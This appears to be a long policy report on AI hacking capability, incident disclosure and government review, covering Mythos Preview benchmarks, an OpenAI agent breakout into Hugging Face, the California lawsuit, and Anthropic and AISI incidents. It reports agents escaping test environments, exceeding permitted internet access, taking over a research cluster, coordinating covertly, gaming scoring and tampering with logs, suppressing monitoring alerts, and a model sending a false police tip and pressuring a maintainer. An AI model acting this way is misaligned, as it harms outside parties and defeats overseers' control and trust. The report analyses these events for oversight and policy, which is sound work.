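| ExploitBench | Take full control of a browser component, using one of 41 known flaws | 21 of 41 | None for any other model in the same setup |
| ExploitGym | Exploit one of 898 known flaws within two hours, with defenses switched off | 157 | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated money from 12 blockchain programs | $35 million | About $20 million for the next best model tested |

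Anthropic ran its own models on all three tests. On ExploitBench, a program scored the attempts, and the academics who built the test checked Anthropic's results and transcripts. This is much stronger evidence than an unsupported claim from the company, but weaker than if the academics had run the model themselves.

The model exploited 157 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym within two hours. This 17% success rate looks less impressive than the other results, but the test's developers estimated that only 60 to 70% of the flaws could give an attacker this much control. The model exploited roughly 27% of those.

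### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on June 11, is the fullest independent review of the public evidence. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single score and plotted it over time. Mythos Preview reached a level in April that the trend since early 2025 would have reached around November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

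A separate measure gives a rough idea of how much progress seven months represents. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the tasks become about 2.8 times as long in seven months, compared with 1.6 times in three months and 6.8 times in 13 months. Epoch's estimate is therefore considerably uncertain, although even the low end is a real advance.

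Epoch's analysis was independent, but it relied partly on tests that Anthropic had run. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from its results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges, and Anthropic had run the model on the first three. AISI's results, which did not come from Anthropic, support the same conclusion.

Epoch also found that informed people had disagreed about GPT-5.5 partly because they were comparing it with different versions of Mythos Preview. Testers had used an early internal version for some comparisons, and that version was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably stronger, and AISI tested that one for its May results. The outside hacking tests in Anthropic's system card also used an early version, so part of the card described a weaker model than the partners received.

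The other reason was saturation. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Several of the first tests used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were saturated. The highest achievable score can also be below 100%, because some tests include faulty or unclear problems. Epoch treated 95% as the limit on CyberGym and suspected that the true limit was lower. Two models with nearly equal scores on a saturated test may differ a great deal on harder problems. *The Decoder*'s headline about AISI's tests, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, was reasonable for the version AISI had tested by then, but misleading about the version partners already had.

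Epoch was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. No unsaturated test measures this skill, so Epoch looked at how many flaws 21 large organizations recorded. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Several partners also praised the model. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it had not found any new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

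But Anthropic was paying for much of the search. If organizations spent five times as much on looking for flaws and found 3.6 times as many, they found fewer flaws per dollar than before, and the jump would not be evidence of a better model. Epoch could not tell how much spending had risen. It concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. A model that can build exploits can also avoid false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

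Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that about 150 more organizations would join. Those flaws matter a great deal to the people who have to patch them, but the count shows little about how much the model had improved unless readers also know what the search cost and how many flaws older models would have found for the same money.

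### Later models

Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos would become widely available within six to 12 months. About four months later, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a central test that had separated Mythos Preview from its rivals. Gooding reported in September, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score, which meant the test was saturated.

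*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 59% of attempts at a set of complete attack scenarios. Mythos Preview had scored 29% on the same set, according to figures Epoch collected. On a newer test involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite".

AISI then tested OpenAI's models on a much harder target, a new range called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had gone through a security review. The builders planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)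 reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

This only partly answers the skeptics' objection that the tests used weak targets, because there was still no security team watching, a setup error gave the models a head start, and AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. Twelve successes out of 12 suggest that the model's success rate on this network is above about 78%, but they give no such figure for any other network. The result shows that hacking ability has kept rising quickly since April, but because it concerns OpenAI's models, it cannot show how good Mythos Preview was.

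In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so someone has to read what a model did before trusting a count of its successes.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

If models like these were as dangerous as Anthropic feared, one might expect more successful attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that officials had seen a surge in patches for several months without a matching surge in attacks. In November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. The Linux project had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding increase in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

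Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. This is consistent with the above, because the attackers were mostly not using newly discovered flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses were new. The attackers had combined existing hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

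The rise therefore supports the general worry about AI and hacking more than the specific claims about Mythos. An attacker exploiting a flaw that the victim should have patched last year does not need a model that can find a 27-year-old bug. The rise also suggests a limit to what withholding a model can achieve. In July, AISI found that leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this lag might not hold for the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If it does hold, withholding a model gives defenders a few months to patch their software.

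Those months are useful only if defenders can keep up. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. After AISI's December results, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* and told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

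### What publication settled and what access added

Anthropic's documents established that the model had found some serious flaws that people had missed for decades, since anyone could examine the patches. The documents also showed that the company took the danger seriously enough to restrict a product it could have sold. They could not establish how far ahead of other models it was, because the tests in the system card were too easy or came from Anthropic alone.

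People outside Anthropic supplied most of the missing information. AISI had access to the model and found that it could complete a whole attack, academics built tests hard enough to distinguish it from rival models, and Epoch noticed that people were comparing different versions. But Anthropic decided who could use the model, which was what Marcus's friend had originally complained about. A law requiring only publication would have produced the system card without guaranteeing any of the outside testing.

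Disclosure could still narrow the remaining disagreement, which is about finding flaws. Anthropic and its partners could publish how much they spent per confirmed flaw, how many reports were false alarms, and what an older model found in the same code on the same budget. None of these figures would reveal an unpatched flaw or help an attacker.

Marcus argued that whether or not Mythos was as frightening as it sounded, the public should not depend on the restraint of individual chief executives, and he called for government oversight and an international treaty. Better figures would not settle that argument. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April was Anthropic's alone, and a less cautious company could have decided differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since cited Mythos as proof that serious risks have arrived, and the US government took its own action on new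 models in June.

The outside evidence also took time. Epoch published its review nine weeks after the launch, which is fast for careful work, but Anthropic had released the model's successor, Mythos 5, two days before the review. Epoch expected its conclusions to hold for Mythos 5 too, although most of its evidence came from the older model.

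## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and what was disclosed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI voluntarily published a good deal about the attack, but other details came out only through Hugging Face, outside investigators and a state subpoena. California alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times but has made only 27 of those incidents public. The state has also cited OpenAI's own research in its lawsuit against the company, and this may make other developers less willing to publish theirs.

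### From an unknown attacker to a lawsuit

Hugging Face reported the incident first. On July 16 it announced that an intruder had breached its systems in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company recognized the attacker as an AI agent but, as the software developer Simon Willison noted, did not yet know which language model it used.

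OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the agents were its own, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had been measuring their hacking skill with its usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI thought they had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, one of the hacking tests that Anthropic had used on Mythos Preview. It described the test environment as highly isolated, credited its own security team with discovering the activity, and did not mention any earlier trouble.

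A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem and OpenAI added seven points to its announcement, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, so no system card would have described it. The agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

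On August 26, 2026, OpenAI revealed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that the trouble had started in May. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages. An OpenAI team noticed the messages in late May and also saw agents using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant the messages were, and OpenAI resumed testing. After attacking Hugging Face, the agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. In its July announcement, OpenAI had mentioned agents moving through its research systems, but not that they had taken over a cluster.

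The same day, three outside investigators published what they had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In a summary of the report under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents had used the shared message board. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

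This corrected the July explanation of why the agents attacked. OpenAI agreed that most of the agents already had the answers, but that they believed the scoring system would also check how they had found those answers. It did not, so breaking into another company did not improve their scores.

The investigation was narrow. Mission Local reported that the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. They covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. They stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about the questions they examined, although OpenAI had helped choose them.

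California Attorney General Rob Bonta then opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. The public learned nothing new about the attack from the subpoena, but OpenAI could no longer decide alone which questions to answer. The state made some of what it learned public when it sued on November 16. Bonta alleges, but has yet to prove, that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information.

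The state's account of how OpenAI discovered the incident conflicts with OpenAI's own. OpenAI reported that an alert on July 19 led its staff to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The state may be counting Hugging Face's public statement of July 16 as informing OpenAI. If not, one account is wrong, and knowing which would show whether OpenAI's monitoring caught the agents late or failed to catch them.

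### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

The main claim about disclosure in the state's complaint, as reported by Xinhua, is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of them.

These figures are the most direct measure so far of the gap between what a developer publishes and what it admits under legal pressure, but they are hard to interpret. The state seems to use "lost control" whenever agents escaped the limits of a test, even if people could easily stop them. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining it. By that standard the known count is zero, because OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked away the research model.

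How much the gap matters also depends on what the other 53 or more incidents were. If an agent briefly opened a web page it should not have, few people would need to know. At least one incident that OpenAI had kept quiet was more serious. Mission Local reported that Reuters had linked the company to an episode in May in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI may since have included it among the 27.

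OpenAI also did not disclose how many tests it ran. Eighty incidents in a thousand tests would be alarming, but eighty in ten million might reflect unusually careful monitoring. Without the total, nobody can fairly compare OpenAI with a company that reports five incidents.

The state may not know either. It alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents and answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, legal pressure has produced a count of the incidents but few of the descriptions needed to judge that count.

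In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the steps it listed: a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organizations, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment. The company also objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has identified.

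The list is accurate but limited, and the notices could explain part of the gap, since an organization can know about an incident that the public does not. But in the statements reporters quoted, OpenAI neither disputed nor explained the two figures. The fact that other labs have the same problem is a better reason to investigate them too than to drop the case against OpenAI.

Other states also want answers, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a coalition of 15. It says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, although OpenAI's first announcement had called the model pre-release. The small mistake matters because the argument for disclosure assumes that officials can interpret what companies publish. Officials who think a released model caused the attack might respond with rules about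 releases, which would not have prevented it.

### The laws behind the lawsuit

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that OpenAI tested dangerous models carelessly and misled people about its precautions. It is not suing under SB 53. A court can treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice, so the state could in principle use a violation of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, but its argument does not depend on one.

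SB 53's reporting duty did not apply to the attack, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. That exclusion makes sense for tests in a closed environment, but much less once the model has left that environment and attacked another company, because the danger to outsiders does not depend on why the developer was running the model.

The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so if each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The other remedies are probably a greater threat to OpenAI. They include giving up any profits from the alleged violations and obeying court orders about how it tests its models.

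### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's July announcement. Their systems had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations.

Anthropic disclosed more on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

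In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and Hugging Face's security team, which caught its intruder within days, was much better placed to notice an attack than the police were to recognize one odd tip among many.

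In July, during one of AISI's own evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. AISI reported the incident and said that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

In its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI went beyond describing events and replayed the scenario to find out why it had happened. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often recognized, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. These results are evidence against the explanation that the model thought everything was part of a game. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they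 also stated more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior may not carry over to ordinary use.

In July, KQED found no similar incident reports from Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI or Chinese companies, but pointed out that incidents could still have happened there. A safety ranking based on how few incidents developers publish could therefore favor the company that detects or discloses the least.

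### A warning shot or a careless test

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe under any definition in use. Nobody died, and the Hugging Face intruders reached five customer datasets. Judging the chance of something much worse from these incidents requires knowing why the agents behaved as they did.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and readers worried about catastrophic risk can cite several findings in its report. Hundreds of agents divided up work without anyone telling them to. One agent reasoned that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This behavior resembles instrumental convergence, one of the concepts in Field's survey. After OpenAI repaired its systems in early July, the agents soon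 regained the internet access they were not supposed to have.

Training seems to have contributed to the incident. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. This partly matches the mechanism in *AI 2027*, where training rewards success more reliably than honesty. But in the scenario, Agent-4 hides from its developer its plans to gain long-term influence, and there is no sign that OpenAI's agents pursued anything beyond a passing score.

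Skeptics can answer that OpenAI told the agents to hack, reduced their safeguards and failed to watch them. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues for separating what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed, and denies that about 17,600 actions amount to a rogue AI. California's lawyers argue similarly, dismissing talk of rogue systems as science fiction and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because a company is easier to hold responsible for a hazard it should have expected.

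The test also pushed the agents toward extreme measures. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the agents attempted all the tasks equally often, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one: (93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47. Much of the trouble therefore came from stuck agents that rarely gave up. Developers may be able to fix this by training models to stop when they are stuck.

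The two readings are compatible, since careless testing explains how the agents got the opportunity but not why so many took it. It is still unclear whether better testing practices can keep up as models become more capable. The July repair is weaker evidence than it first appears on METR's crux about models that evade shutdown. OpenAI's staff were fixing an outage at the time and did not know there was a group of agents to stop, and they stopped the agents once they knew.

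### What candor costs

California's lawyers drew some of their evidence from OpenAI's own publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited two of them. In October the company had disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The argument for disclosure depends on developers publishing findings like these, but a company's lawyers may now advise against publishing more.

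A simple model shows how large this effect could be, and why it might not occur. Suppose a company cares only about money and has discovered an incident that outsiders do not know about. Disclosing it costs *D*. Hiding it costs nothing unless someone exposes it, which has probability *q* and costs *H*. The company should disclose if *D* is less than *q* × *H*, or in other words if the chance of exposure is above *D* / *H*. With invented figures:

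| Legal situation | Cost of disclosing | Cost of exposed concealment | Company discloses if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits | $10 million | $50 million | 20% |
| States use disclosures as evidence | $20 million | $50 million | 40% |
| States also punish concealment | $20 million | $100 million | 20% |
| States punish concealment and protect prompt reports | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |

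Bonta's lawsuit could make it riskier for developers both to publish research and to keep incidents quiet, because the state uses OpenAI's research against the company and also faults it for not disclosing incidents. The net effect on candor is therefore unclear, and may depend on which part of the case succeeds. Other companies would have reason to be more careful about what they promise if the state won mainly because OpenAI's assurances were false, but to publish less if it won mainly because OpenAI published unflattering research.

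The chance that outsiders will discover an incident also varies a lot. Hugging Face was bound to notice an attack on its servers, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence once it knew its agents were responsible. Outsiders might never have learned about the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. Liability is most likely to discourage companies from reporting internal near misses, and those reports could give the earliest warning.

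A company can avoid the choice by not looking for incidents. OpenAI found much of the misbehavior by rechecking records with improved monitors, and the state could then cite OpenAI's count of incidents. A developer with worse monitoring would have had fewer incidents to disclose. Any legal penalty that depends on known incidents has this flaw unless the law also requires companies to look for them.

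### Ways to get fuller reports

Mandatory reporting would remove most of developers' choice about whether to disclose incidents. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for rules forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to broaden SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, which would at least address companies that prefer not to look for them.

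OpenAI's proposed definition is narrow. It covers "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify. The false police tip probably would not, since Claude obtained nothing confidential, and neither would the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, which involved no third party. A broader definition would catch these cases but might send officials too many trivial reports. One compromise would be to require a short notice of every escape from a test environment and a full report only when agents reach someone else's systems or gain control of the developer's.

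Cost is the usual objection to broader duties. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who thinks such rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. He also accepts that the protections may be necessary. The objection has some force against continuous monitoring, which OpenAI itself found expensive, but much less against incident reports, because SB 53 covers only developers that train models above a very high computing threshold, and those developers can afford to file reports.

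Developers might disclose more detail through a confidential channel than a public one. In aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others and removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them within ten days. But those reports come from a very large number of people, while AI has only a handful of frontier developers, so experts could often guess which company an anonymized report described. If officials removed enough detail to prevent this, other developers might learn too little from the report to avoid the same mistake.

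How much a company discloses also depends on who receives the information. OpenAI gave its total of more than 80 incidents to the attorney general's office, which cited it in a lawsuit. Prosecutors normally use admissions this way, but a company will not volunteer much to an office that may sue it. To get fuller disclosure, safety reports would have to go to a separate body, with legal limits on what it could pass on.

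Legal protection for prompt reports would directly make it less risky for companies to be candid. But a careless company could escape responsibility for an incident by reporting it quickly. Lawmakers could limit this by protecting only the report. The state could not use it as evidence, but could still sue over the underlying conduct with evidence from elsewhere, such as the victim's records, and victims could still claim damages. This would work well for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the victim had its own evidence, but less well for incidents inside a company, where the developer holds nearly all the evidence and a protected report might be the only way anyone else learns what happened.

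METR wants independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, these would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the agents had deceived people, and then trace the behavior to its causes in training. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to release basic facts quickly. Investigators would need deep access to the developer's records. In the Hugging Face case, investigators had six days and agreed to leave out OpenAI's own failures, so a law would probably have to guarantee them more time and the right to choose their questions.

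## Confidential US government review of new models

A developer can also show its evidence only to the government. The US government began building a system for this in June 2026, and within a month its interventions had taken two models offline and delayed the full release of a third. A legislature could hardly have acted that fast. But the public has seen little of the evidence behind those decisions, and in November the government was still refusing to publish the rules for future reviews.

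### The order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up two things.

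One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The other was a voluntary framework, designed with AI developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next.

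The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The order doesn't define these partners or limit how long they can have a model to themselves. It also doesn't specify what happens if officials are still worried when the 30 days run out. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it as a threat to innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

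The classified threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology could stay below it.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. But it leaves intact agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the power to control exports, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

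### Nineteen days offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners and Claude Fable 5, a version with tighter safeguards, to the public. On June 12, it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

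Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The severity of this is still in dispute. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking ability of the stronger model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. The company reported that all eight other models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

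Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those eight models could test its claim. If the claim is right, the directive removed almost no danger, because an attacker could have used another model. Amazon told Fox Business that it doesn't share the details of its discussions with governments.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Access to both models returned on July 1.

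Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the models had to be withdrawn. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the June order.

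Early government access had not prevented any of this. Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, but the finding that alarmed officials came from a company after the release.

### GPT-5.6 and a forecast made just before

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of organizations, saying the government had asked it to. Steptoe, a law firm, put the number at about 20, all approved by the White House. The list was not public, and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The administration then cleared a broad launch, which took place on July 9.

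LEAP had just asked its forecasters about this kind of event. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release for safety reasons by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected a restriction soon cited Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and the enforcement powers that the EU would gain in August 2026. Those who expected it later thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release.

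The survey closed on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's letter. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the letter did not count, because the question concerned initial release and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had already been released. GPT-5.6 is harder to judge because the limit applied before its public release, but OpenAI had agreed to a request, and it is debatable whether a government has "restricted" a release by asking. The institute was still monitoring GPT-5.6 when it published the forecasts.

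Even if neither event counts, the panel probably expected government action to come later than it will. A 25% chance by 2028 equals 1 to 1.5% a month if the probability is spread evenly, and two events that almost qualified followed within 16 days of the survey's close. Some respondents may have answered before Trump signed the order, since the survey opened on May 19.

### A framework for invited companies

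The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely partly on memory.

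What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended or heard about these meetings. The right-hand column follows Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4:

| | Executive order | Framework, as sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
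| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Security during review | Protections for confidentiality and against insiders | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' use |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
| Trusted partners | No criteria | Unclear, including whether foreign governments could qualify |

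One source told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model in effect told companies they would know one when they were making it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That spares reviewers from testing unfinished products, but it would leave out systems like the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release. The framework also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9.

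Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued several agencies for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). In September the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the framework had been revealed only "very partly". At the end of October, the White House's cyber office withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, citing national security among other grounds (Reed, 2026, *White House withholds AI testing framework records*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

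### Why keep the evidence confidential

Some of this evidence would be dangerous to publish. Attackers can use a list of unpatched flaws, or a method for getting around a model's safeguards that the developer has not yet blocked. Publishing test questions also lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. A classified test avoids this, so its scores should stay meaningful for longer.

Developers may also be more candid in private. After the June episode, Anthropic promised the government early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, computing power, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and reports on misuse before publication. California's SB 53 requires far less. Anthropic had just lost its two best products for 19 days, which may have made it more willing to promise these things, but fear can't be the whole explanation because the company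 had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years.

The government can also act faster than outside reviewers. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's launch, while outside reviewers of Mythos Preview needed nine weeks to publish a thorough assessment. A response within three days would matter a great deal if a model really did let strangers break into hospitals. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier argued in the spring for developers to share models early with CAISI, and says this would need no new law.

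Another Just Security article calls the government's benchmark "a sturdy foundation" for reviewing frontier models, because it could show when a model has become dangerous at hacking. But the article criticizes the review for not being binding.

These are good reasons to keep test questions, bypass methods and unpatched flaws secret, but much weaker reasons to hide the rest. An examination board can publish the pass mark and the results without publishing next year's questions. AISI had confidential access to Mythos Preview and published its findings within weeks. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is not classified, although the benchmarks and thresholds are.

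### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check whether the officials are right. Ball, who asked in 2024 for more disclosure by developers and later served in the Trump administration, called the June directive "simply cartoonish". Steptoe reported that he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. His uncertainty, despite his background, is a good argument for publishing the officials' reasons.

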